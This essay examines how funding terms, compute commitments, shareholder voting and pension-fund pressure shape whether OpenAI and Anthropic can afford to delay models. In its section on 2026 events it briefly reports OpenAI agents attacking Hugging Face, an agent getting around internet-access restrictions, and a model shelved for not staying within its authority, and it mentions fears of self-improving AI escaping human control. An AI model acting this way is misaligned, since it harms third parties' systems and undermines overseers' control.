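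OpenAI was nevertheless seeking more money by the autumn. It first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, which relied on unnamed sources. Two investors put the starting valuation at $1.5 trillion in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). By November 6, OpenAI had received about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and expected to raise no more than $20 billion in all.

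That valuation was 47 percent higher than in March, so investors had not lost faith in OpenAI. But shares in AI companies had fallen sharply, and Hindustan Times reported worries about the cost of data centers and about new obstacles to building them after the US midterm elections.

Investors in this round restrained OpenAI's spending, apparently for financial reasons. It is unclear whether this makes OpenAI more cautious about its models. With less money it can buy less computing capacity, which may slow its research. But it also has to earn more of what it spends, which gives it a reason to release products sooner.

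### Money that depends on revenue

Anthropic had no cap to remove, but its suppliers have attached other conditions to their money. The company published many of the contracts with its prospectus in October 2026, with key figures blacked out. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, but the targets are secret.

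Broadcom, a chip company, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of convertible notes from Anthropic, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Anthropic can use the notes only to pay rent on Broadcom's chips and cannot draw cash. Anthropic pays 9 percent interest on notes issued in normal conditions and 13 percent on notes issued during what the contract calls a Breach Period. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which summarizes a Fortune article, reports that the higher rate applies if Anthropic misses revenue conditions. Broadcom may then also convert the notes into shares at 85 percent of the market price.

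Suppose Anthropic issued all $42 billion of notes at once. Unpaid interest compounds quarterly, so after a year it would owe about $3.9 billion in interest at the normal rate, or about $5.7 billion at the higher one. If Broadcom then converted the original $42 billion at the discount, it would receive shares worth about $49 billion. A company worth more than $1 trillion could afford these penalties, and might reasonably accept them to avoid releasing a dangerous model.

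A default would be much more serious. Anthropic warned investors that certain failures to make payments or meet other obligations could make a large part of its lease obligations due immediately and limit its use of the $42 billion facility, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. Anthropic could lose this credit when it needed it most. Delaying a model would be dangerous mainly if it left the company short of cash, since a delay is not in itself a missed payment.

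| Money | Condition | If the company misses it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2024 round, $6.6 billion | Reorganize within two years | Investors can reclaim their money or renegotiate | Press reports |
| OpenAI's 2025 round, up to $40 billion | Reorganize by December 31, 2025 | The total falls to $20 billion | SoftBank's announcement |
| Amazon's further $15 billion for Anthropic | Reach set levels of computing capacity | Amazon need not pay the next installment | Published contract, levels blacked out |
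| Google's $30 billion for Anthropic | Revenue targets, if Google applies them | Google can hold back the money | Published contract, targets blacked out |
| Broadcom's notes for Anthropic, up to $42 billion | Revenue conditions | 13% interest instead of 9%, and conversion at a discount | Published contract for the rates; UA.News for the revenue conditions and discount |

Nobody outside these companies can tell whether a six-month delay would make Anthropic miss a revenue target. Targets well below its current revenue would put little pressure on it, but if they assume rapid growth, Anthropic could lose money and favorable terms by missing a few months of sales.

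Broadcom has also guaranteed some of Anthropic's rent. In October 2026, four financial firms agreed to finance a new company that will spend $63 billion on Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the new company can sell the equipment, and if the sale raises less than 72.5 percent of the outstanding debt, Broadcom will pay the difference. For example, if the debt stood at $50 billion and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $16.25 billion and the lenders would lose $13.75 billion.

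The guarantee gives Broadcom a reason to want Anthropic's revenue to keep growing, but also a reason to be lenient if Anthropic falls behind. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA told Fortune that the chips would be harder than Nvidia's to lease to another company, because fewer companies can use them. Broadcom might therefore prefer to give Anthropic more time rather than take the chips back.

### Bills that arrive whether or not a model ships

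Anthropic's computing commitments have grown even faster than its revenue. At the end of 2025, it had $54.6 billion of noncancelable commitments, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* put the total at $895.4 billion in early November. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reported that Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases eight days later. The 2025 figure covers a narrower set of contracts, so the comparison somewhat overstates the growth. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would need about 13 years to earn $900.9 billion in revenue.

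Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion of this by September 30, 2027, and much of the rest runs until 2045. If it uses less of Google's capacity than it promised to buy, it "must pay Google the difference", according to a draft prospectus quoted in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. It owes Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033 and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

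Some contracts are more flexible. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Anthropic can end its agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice from 2027. At the current price of $1.25 billion a month, ending it would save $15 billion a year.

Anthropic's customers have made much weaker commitments. Usage-based sales provided 79 percent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and five customers provided about a quarter. If a rival released a much better model while Anthropic waited, Anthropic's sales could fall within weeks, while most of its computing bills stayed the same.

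However, Anthropic can also pay these bills by selling more use of its existing models, without releasing a new one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic has said that customers want more computing capacity than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.9 billion on computing. Less than a third of that went to serving customers and, by the article's estimate, about two-thirds went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic paused training for a few months, it could offer some of that capacity to customers, which might even increase revenue.

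Slowing down would become harder as new equipment arrives. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. That is about one and a half times what Anthropic was earning in the third quarter of 2026. The company orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to guess future demand. If it orders capacity for a new model and then holds the model back, it may have to pay for capacity it doesn't need yet.

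### How long Anthropic could wait

By a rough calculation, Anthropic had about $237 billion to fund a delay after its November listing and private share sale. It held about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June 2026. UA.News gives a figure of $146.6 billion for the end of September, but this includes bank credit lines, so the June figure is the safer starting point. The listing and share sale raised more than $107 billion, and the calculation assumes that fees and sales by existing shareholders took about $2 billion of that.

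The calculation assumes that Anthropic pays its computing suppliers $70.7 billion in the first year and $103 billion in the second, the average cost of its five largest deals. It assumes that other costs stay at their third-quarter level, which was about 45 percent of revenue, or $31 billion a year. It also assumes that the company borrows nothing, raises no more money and cuts no costs.

Revenue is the hardest figure to predict. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $68 billion. Customers might keep spending at that rate while they wait for the new model, or enough of them might switch to a competitor to cut revenue in half. Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together receive 86 percent of what businesses spend on AI models through APIs (software connections), so many customers have an obvious alternative. In the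 most extreme case, Anthropic would withdraw all its models and have no revenue.

| Length of delay | Revenue stays at $68 billion a year | Revenue falls by half at once | Revenue stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | $220 billion left | $203 billion left | $186 billion left |
| 12 months | $203 billion left | $169 billion left | $135 billion left |
| 24 months | $137 billion left | $69 billion left | $1 billion left |

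Anthropic could therefore easily survive a six-month delay, and could survive a year's delay even with no revenue. A lack of cash would not force it to release a model that its testers had found to be dangerous. If the directors said after a few months that the company could not afford to wait longer, they would probably mean that it was losing customers or that its share price was falling.

A two-year delay would be more dangerous than it looks from the table. With revenue still at $68 billion, Anthropic would by then be losing $66 billion a year and would use up its remaining $137 billion in about two more years. To cover its costs in the second year, it would need about $134 billion in revenue, roughly twice its annualized third-quarter revenue. Managers would look for new investors long before the money ran out, and those investors would see a company whose sales had stopped growing while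 its costs rose.

The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. Part of Anthropic's operating costs is shares given to employees, which use no cash, and Broadcom's notes could pay some of the rent. But suppliers might deliver expensive equipment sooner than expected, and the calculation omits any data center spending outside the commitments.

### Why the same money adds pressure

A large funding round gives a company time to slow down only if the company doesn't commit the money to expansion. Anthropic's costs exceeded its revenue by only about 3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. If it had stopped growing then and signed no contracts for more capacity, $237 billion would have covered its losses for more than a century. With the new computing bills and the same revenue, the money would last about four years.

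Anthropic made these spending commitments because it expects to grow. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* notes that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had more cash than Anthropic at the end of June. But it estimates that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recover what it has promised to spend. Investors who bought shares in November were paying for the same growth. Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur, told Observer that Anthropic has to persuade its shareholders that caution helps it compete.

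Money from a stock market listing may still leave more room for caution than money from suppliers. Someone who buys Anthropic shares on Nasdaq cannot attach a revenue target to them or demand repayment if the company slows down. According to UA.News, Anthropic says a listing could give it more freedom to choose equipment and funding sources. It now has less need for the conditional money from Google and Broadcom. But share prices change every day, so managers learn immediately when investors dislike a decision.

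A company also has more room to slow down if it raises money before signing its computing contracts, because it can still sign fewer of them. Anthropic had already signed most of its contracts when it listed, so much of the money it raised in November will pay for those contracts.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the dangers of its models. The company had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported. Anthropic raised about $30 billion in the same month, but nobody has shown that investors asked for the change, and a company worried about its rivals would have had reason to make it anyway.

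OpenAI slowed down after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until August 28. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its authority, according to The Wall Street Journal.

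OpenAI made these decisions when it was about to ask investors for at least $30 billion. Nobody has shown that investors requested the pauses or tried to prevent them. The shelved model may have contributed to the lower valuation in November, but the fall in AI shares is enough to explain it, and Anthropic's expected valuation fell in the same weeks. The pauses show that OpenAI's managers were willing to slow down shortly before raising money.

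OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026 gave it more time to raise private money, Nairametrics reported. The decision came amid widespread concern that AI companies were overvalued, so investors' mood probably influenced it, although no particular investor is known to have asked for it. By staying private, OpenAI also avoids daily share-price reactions to its safety decisions.

People who bought Anthropic shares in November could have seen signs that the company might slow down. Its prospectus disclosed a month-long pause in training, Hindustan Times reported, and Dario Amodei had publicly called for slower progress in AI in September.

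Soon after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is usually the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data. He called the decision precautionary and said no safety incident had caused it. The company wanted time to protect its models better against theft and to improve its methods for making them behave as intended.

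Anthropic also postponed some product launches and the full internal use of an advanced model, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. It moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei proposed a law requiring a pause of 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic would test a 14-day wait before using new models to help improve later ones.

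Under the assumptions above, Anthropic would lose about $4 billion in six weeks if revenue stayed flat, less than 2 percent of its money. A 90-day pause would cost about $8 billion. Postponing pre-training would probably cost less at first, because Anthropic can keep selling its existing models and would not have had the new one ready for months.

Investors do not seem to have objected. HuffPost Greece (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic's shares were up 8 percent at $99 around the time of the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence, since other news may have moved it, but the rise makes it unlikely that many shareholders saw the delay as a disaster. No investor is known to have asked for the delay, and the founders' votes meant public shareholders could not have prevented it.

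Amodei said Anthropic might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. A longer delay would test investors' patience more. The first equipment from the $63 billion Broadcom deal is due in 2027, and Anthropic will then owe rent on it whether or not the next model is ready.

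## Whether investors want caution

Investors may want a company to be careful because an accident would cost them money, or because they care about the people it might hurt. The strength of the financial reason depends on what else they own.

Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion has finished a new model. If it releases the model now, there is a 2 percent chance of a disaster that makes its shares worthless. More testing would cut that chance to 1 percent, but the delay would cost the company $50 billion.

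For shareholders who own nothing else, the delay reduces the expected loss by 1 percent of $1,000 billion, or $10 billion. That is much less than the delay costs, so they refuse it. They would refuse even if the tests removed the danger completely, since that would reduce their expected loss by only $20 billion.

If the disaster would also cost other people $10 trillion, the delay reduces society's expected loss by $110 billion, and society should accept it. A universal owner with $60 trillion of shares in other companies should also accept the delay if those shares would lose a tenth of their value in the disaster. The delay reduces its expected loss by $60 billion on those shares and $10 billion on the AI company.

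| Who decides | Expected loss avoided | Cost of delay | Decision | Smallest cut in risk that would justify the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders who own only this company | $10 billion | $50 billion | Refuse | 5 percentage points |
| Universal owner | $70 billion | $50 billion | Accept | 0.7 points |
| Society | $110 billion | $50 billion | Accept | 0.5 points |

Nobody knows the real probabilities, and small disagreements about them matter. A universal owner who thought the tests would lower the risk by only half a percentage point would refuse the delay too.

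Competition can change the answer in either direction. If customers switch to a listed rival during the delay, a universal owner recovers some of the lost $50 billion through its shares in the rival. It recovers much less if they switch to a private company such as OpenAI. And if the rival's model is just as dangerous, the delay prevents less harm.

No investor owns the whole market, but a fund with 5 percent of every company would reach the same decision, because its costs and savings would both be a twentieth as large. An index fund may have even more reason to accept a delay at a newly listed company. Index providers generally weight a company by the shares that are free to trade, and Anthropic sold only about 6 percent of itself, according to The Business Times. A fund that bought 5 percent of those shares would own 0.3 percent of Anthropic. If it also held 5 percent of Amazon and Alphabet,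 it would indirectly own about another 1.4 percent. If the company in the example had the same owners as Anthropic, the delay would cost this fund about $0.9 billion and save it about $3.2 billion.

### Why fund managers may not act like universal owners

James Hawley and Andrew Williams set out the theory of universal ownership in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000). They argued that a large pension fund cannot escape the damage its companies do to one another, because a cost that one company avoids falls on others that the fund owns. Later work has mostly concerned climate change. In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), the legal scholar Madison Condon argued that diversified investors can gain by making oil companies cut their emissions, even if those companies lose value.

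People who apply the theory to AI have less evidence to work with than those who apply it to climate change. Economists can roughly estimate the cost of another ton of carbon dioxide, but they have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how one would affect share prices. A calculation based on portfolio value also leaves out some of the worst outcomes, in which the investors themselves would die.

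Fund managers may have little reason to act even when their fund would gain. In the example, a manager whose clients own 5 percent of every company would gain them $1 billion by securing the delay. At a fee of 0.05 percent a year, the manager would earn only $500,000 more a year. Clients of competing funds would gain just as much even if their managers did nothing. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argue in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019) that index fund managers therefore spend too little on overseeing companies and defer too readily to executives.

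Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor who doubts that corporate governance can control AI, is also skeptical of universal owners. In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023), he points out that much of the harm from climate change falls on people and places outside the funds' portfolios. Large managers also run many funds with different holdings and owe separate duties to the clients of each. A manager that pressed AI companies to slow down might help clients in a broad index fund but lose money for clients in a technology fund.

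Fund managers may also fear legal trouble. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares in coal companies to restrict coal production in breach of competition law. The three firms denied it. A fund manager that asked several competing AI companies to delay their models might expect a similar lawsuit. In February 2025, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, warned large investors that they might have to make fuller disclosures if they pressed a company's management to change policy, for example by threatening to vote against directors.

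The managers' voting records fit this pessimistic account. In the 2024 voting season, Vanguard supported none of about 400 environmental and social proposals at American companies, and BlackRock supported about 4 percent of those it considered. Both said that many proposals were too prescriptive or had little to do with shareholders' returns. That may have been true, but a committed universal owner would presumably have found more than a handful worth supporting.

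### What shareholders have voted for

Shareholder proposals are the most direct evidence of what investors in listed AI companies want. The table gives rounded results for some AI proposals and for one on children's safety, which also concerns how Meta's software chooses what people see. The last column assumes insiders voted against each proposal. For Meta, the lower figure assumes outside shareholders voted all their shares, and the higher figure assumes they voted only 80 percent of them.

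| Company and meeting | Request | Share of all votes | Share without insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on the risks of using outside data improperly to develop AI | About 36% | About 36% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on the risks of false information from generative AI | About 17% | 44–50% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Targets and figures on children's safety | About 18% | 46–53% |
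| Amazon, May 2024 | Board committee on AI and human rights | About 10% | About 11% |
| Alphabet, by May 2026 | Action on false information from Google's AI | Under 15% | 28.9%, by Open MIC's count |

At Meta, a proposal can fail badly and still have the support of about half the outside shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg casts about 61 percent of the votes, which leaves at most 39 percent for everyone else. If a proposal he opposes wins 20 percent of the votes cast, it has won 51 percent of the outside votes (20 of 39). If the owners of a fifth of the outside shares don't vote, the same result means it won 59 percent of the outside votes.

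Companies don't always publish these separate results, so campaigners often have to work them out. A group of pension funds and other institutional investors is writing guidance on how companies with unequal voting rights should disclose the results, according to Stapleton (2026), in *Pension schemes form working group to tackle dual-class share disclosure*.

The support at Meta is consistent with Hart and Zingales's argument that shareholders may vote for cleaner conduct even if they would sell to someone who behaves worse. But none of these proposals would have required anyone to give up much profit, since a report costs a company like Meta very little. An investor can also vote for a report just to find out how large a risk is. Microsoft's shareholders gave the most support to a request from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, and those who voted for it may have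 been thinking of copyright lawsuits rather than public safety.

The proposals in the table also concern familiar harms, such as false information, misuse of data and danger to children. None is about preventing a company's models from escaping human control or helping someone make a biological weapon. The committee proposed at Amazon might have discussed such dangers, but its stated subject was human rights. These results are therefore weak evidence of how shareholders would vote on a catastrophic risk.

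SEC rules help explain why shareholders ask for reports rather than delays. A company can exclude a shareholder proposal that deals with its ordinary business or tries to micromanage the company. When to release a product is usually an ordinary business decision, so a company would have a good case for excluding a request to hold back a particular model. A request for a report on how the board oversees catastrophic risk would be harder to exclude.

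### Harder rules for filing proposals

Shareholders have found it harder to get proposals onto the ballot since 2025. That February, the SEC's staff gave companies more room to argue that a proposal was not significant to their business. In November, the staff announced that, for the coming proxy season, they would stop ruling on most requests to exclude proposals. A company that wanted to exclude one only had to state that it had a reasonable basis. Shareholders could still sue, but few would pay for a lawsuit over a non-binding vote.

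More than a dozen state officials who oversee public money, including the treasurers of California, Illinois and Massachusetts, objected in a letter to the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins (Comptroller of Maryland, *Comptroller Lierman Joins Fiscal Officers Warning Securities and Exchange Commission*, 2025). They offered to work with him to keep American markets "the most trusted and transparent in the world" (Steiner, Frerichs and colleagues, *Joint Letter to SEC Chair Paul Atkins November 2025*, 2025).

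An older rule especially disadvantages shareholders of founder-controlled companies. Under limits the SEC adopted in 2020, a company can exclude a proposal that shareholders have already voted on three times in five years if it won less than 25 percent of the vote the last time. The total includes the founder's votes, so if Meta's founder opposes a proposal, it needs 64 percent of the outside votes to reach 25 percent, and more if some outside shareholders don't vote. The company could therefore exclude a proposal that most outside shareholders had supported, unless its backers changed the subject sufficiently.

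Anthropic's new shareholders will have to wait before they can file anything under these rules. Someone with $25,000 of shares must have held them for a year, and someone with less for two or three years. People who bought in the November 2026 listing will probably be too late to file for the 2027 annual meeting, although some earlier holders may qualify.

### The letters to Anthropic

Some pension officials asked Anthropic to be cautious before it listed. On October 15, 2026, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, urged the company to postpone the listing until it had addressed concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, CNA reported. He wrote to Dario Amodei, who had called the month before for slower progress in AI. Levine argued that Anthropic should be just as prudent in choosing when to list, and that investors also needed to assess the problems it had described.

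Levine oversees pension funds with about $330 billion for more than 750,000 people, according to Daily Sabah. But the pension funds had only about $7 million invested in Anthropic, through private equity funds, or about 0.002 percent of their assets. They would have lost very little from a delay, so it was easier for Levine to ask for one than it would be for an investor with billions invested. He also had little to bargain with, because Anthropic didn't need the city's money.

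Six state financial officers also wrote to Anthropic before the listing. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, had asked Morgan Stanley, one of the banks selling the shares, to postpone the sale. On November 10, SOC published a letter to prospective investors urging caution.

In late October, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate's banking committee, told Amodei that Anthropic's technology needed more scrutiny before it became "intertwined with the public capital markets". She noted that public pension funds had already raised concerns about the company's risks to society, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant*. Warren's own concerns were partly financial, as she feared that large swings in the share price of such a big company would hurt ordinary savers.

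Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Levine's letter. It published its prospectus 11 days after the letter and listed its shares five weeks after the letter. The company later postponed training its next model, which partly addressed Levine's concern about pace, but it had already raised the money. Amodei is not known to have linked that decision to any of the letters.

Pension officials' letters to SpaceX a few months earlier had mostly been about protecting investors from Musk, whereas Levine also asked Anthropic to deal with dangers to the public. In May 2026, Levine joined New York State's comptroller and the head of CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund, in objecting to SpaceX's planned governance. Their institutions managed more than $1 trillion, and they called the structure the most favorable to managers ever brought to American markets at that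 scale (NYC Comptroller, 2026). In June, officials and pension funds from several states, including Illinois, Oregon and Colorado, raised further concerns about shareholders' rights (Comptroller of Maryland, 2026).

Levine and most state treasurers are elected, so they may have political as well as financial reasons to challenge a powerful AI company. Their concerns may still be sincere, but the letters are better evidence of what some public officials want than of what most investors want. None of Anthropic's largest shareholders is known to have signed one.

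### What the buyers asked about

While Levine and others called for a delay, investors were competing to buy the shares. A week before the listing, they had ordered about six times as many as were on offer, according to Reuters reporting cited by Financial Express. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, tv3.lt's *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą* reported. That beat the record SpaceX had set in June.

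The order figure exaggerates how many shares investors wanted. Bankers had said that existing backers would get priority, so new investors could expect fewer shares than they asked for. A fund that wanted $10 million of shares might have ordered $30 million. The Business Times reported that some investors who expected large allocations were already reselling parts of them at a premium of 3 to 5 percent. Some buyers may therefore have wanted a quick profit rather than a long-term stake in Anthropic.

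Reuters found that large investors mainly wanted to know whether Anthropic could stay ahead of Google and other competitors, and whether its Claude models could attract many customers outside computer programming. Both questions concern growth. Investors may also have asked about safety in private meetings, but Reuters did not report it as a main concern.

Many people who warned against buying Anthropic's shares were worried about the price. Michael Burry, who famously bet against the American housing market before 2008, called the company "priced for optimism" and said he did not plan to buy. Jack Selby of the venture firm Copper Sky pointed out that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue was not recurring. Jay Ritter, the finance professor who studies listings, calculated that Anthropic would need annual profits of about $200 billion to be worth $4 trillion. Greater caution by Anthropic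 would not resolve any of these objections, and a slower release schedule might strengthen them.

A few people asked investors to consider safety. At least 80 researchers, executives and academics signed a statement calling Anthropic reckless, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They objected that the company was racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such systems might escape human control. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of boasting to prospective investors that self-improving AI was their "competitive advantage". If he is right, Anthropic expected one of AI's most dangerous uses to appeal to investors.

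Anthropic's prospectus devoted more than 90 pages to risks and warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Both the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq index rose on the day it appeared, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*. A whole market can rise for many reasons, so the gain is not evidence that investors dismissed the warnings. One analyst in the article expected investors to demand higher returns from AI companies for a while because of the risks. Another thought the disclosures would help in the long term because they showed that managers understood the problem.

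### Savers who buy automatically

Many people acquired Anthropic shares without deciding to. New York City's pension funds track the Russell 3000, an index of most large and medium-sized American companies, and a spokesperson for Levine said they would "automatically become long-term investors" once Anthropic joined the index. If $80 billion of the city's money tracks the index and Anthropic makes up 0.1 percent of the index, the funds would own $80 million of Anthropic shares, more than 11 times what they had when Levine wrote his letter.

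Index funds as a group could hold much more. The research firm Intropic estimates that they will buy up to 30 percent of the shares that Anthropic sold. At 30 percent, they would own about 294 million shares, which would cost about $24 billion at the offering price.

Officials with different politics have objected to these automatic purchases. In May 2026, Montana's Republican attorney general, Austin Knudsen, and nine others warned that state pension funds would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI once it listed, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). They were worried about Sam Altman's personal investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, not about dangerous models. In *Treasurer Steiner's Statement About SpaceX's Initial Public Offering (IPO)*, Oregon's treasurer, Elizabeth Steiner, who invests more than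 $147 billion, criticized index providers for changing their rules to let SpaceX in quickly.

Index providers' rules could give investors more influence than their votes do. In 2017, after the social media company Snap sold shares without voting rights, S&P Dow Jones Indices barred new companies with unequal voting rights from the S&P 500. The rule gave companies that wanted index funds' money a reason to offer equal votes, until S&P dropped it in 2023. An index provider could in theory require independent safety tests, but its customers mostly want an index that matches the market, and leaving out a trillion-dollar company would make that harder.

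A pension fund can also tell its managers to track an index without Anthropic. But if the shares then rise, its members will have less money than people in ordinary index funds, and its trustees may have to defend the decision. Levine asked Anthropic to delay listing its shares, which would have avoided this problem because no fund could have bought them on the exchange.

Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some pension funds had already invested through venture funds and stood to gain from the listing. Spark Capital's stake, for example, was worth about nine times what it had paid. At that return, a pension fund that had put in $10 million would end up with about $74 million if the venture firm kept a fifth of the profit. Its trustees might share Levine's worries about safety and still not want to postpone the listing.

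### Whether Meta's settlement proved shareholders right

Children's safety at Meta is the best test so far of shareholders' warnings. By 2020, some shareholders were asking the company, then called Facebook, to report on whether encrypting messages would make it harder to detect the sexual exploitation of children. Later proposals asked for targets and figures that would show whether children were becoming safer. Zuckerberg's votes ensured that all of them failed.

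Meta's agreement in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion supports the shareholders' view that the company was running a large financial risk. The amount equals about 28 percent of its third-quarter revenue of $64.6 billion. However, the shareholders had mostly asked for information. Meta could have published the reports and targets without making its products safer, and it would then have faced the same claims.

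It is also unclear whether ignoring the warnings cost shareholders money overall. Meta's revenue from 2020 to 2024 was about $620 billion. If stronger protection for children would have reduced its profit over those years by more than $18 billion, or about 3 percent of revenue, shareholders may have been better off without it. They also gained by paying later, because for an investor who wants a return of 10 percent a year, paying $18 billion in five years is equivalent to paying about $11 billion today.

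A universal owner would reach a less favorable result, because it would also count what injured children cost schools, health insurers and future employers. Shareholders who care about the children themselves would not measure the harm by the settlement, and they may have been right to object even if Meta had paid nothing.

The precedent is less useful for sudden catastrophes. Meta's shareholders had years to collect evidence, and the company survived to pay. If an AI model caused a disaster on its first release, shareholders would have no earlier victims to cite, and the company might not have enough money to compensate anyone.

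### Share prices after safety incidents

If investors wanted caution, shares might be expected to fall when an AI company had a serious accident. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have been a good test if OpenAI had had listed shares. Its private valuation was 47 percent higher in November than in March, although eight states had sued it in October for allegedly concealing risks. Investors did not abandon the company, though they might have valued it even more highly without the attack.

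Microsoft's share price is a poor measure of how investors value OpenAI. At OpenAI's March valuation, Microsoft's stake was worth roughly $200 billion. If the attack had persuaded investors that OpenAI was worth 10 percent less, the stake would have lost about $20 billion, or 0.7 percent of Microsoft's $3 trillion value. Shares often move by more than that in a day for unrelated reasons.

SpaceX's shares fell that July because early backers were expected to sell. AI shares fell again in the autumn, after Amodei called for slower progress, and estimates of Anthropic's value dropped from as much as $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion. Investors had other reasons to sell then, including fears of a bubble and an espionage scandal that tv3.lt reported had forced out Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Nobody has separated the effect of safety concerns from the effects of these other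 factors.

Anthropic's listing makes it easier to compare how its shares and those of other AI companies moved on the day it announced its training delay. One announcement is not enough to establish a pattern, but researchers could repeat the comparison after each new delay or accident.
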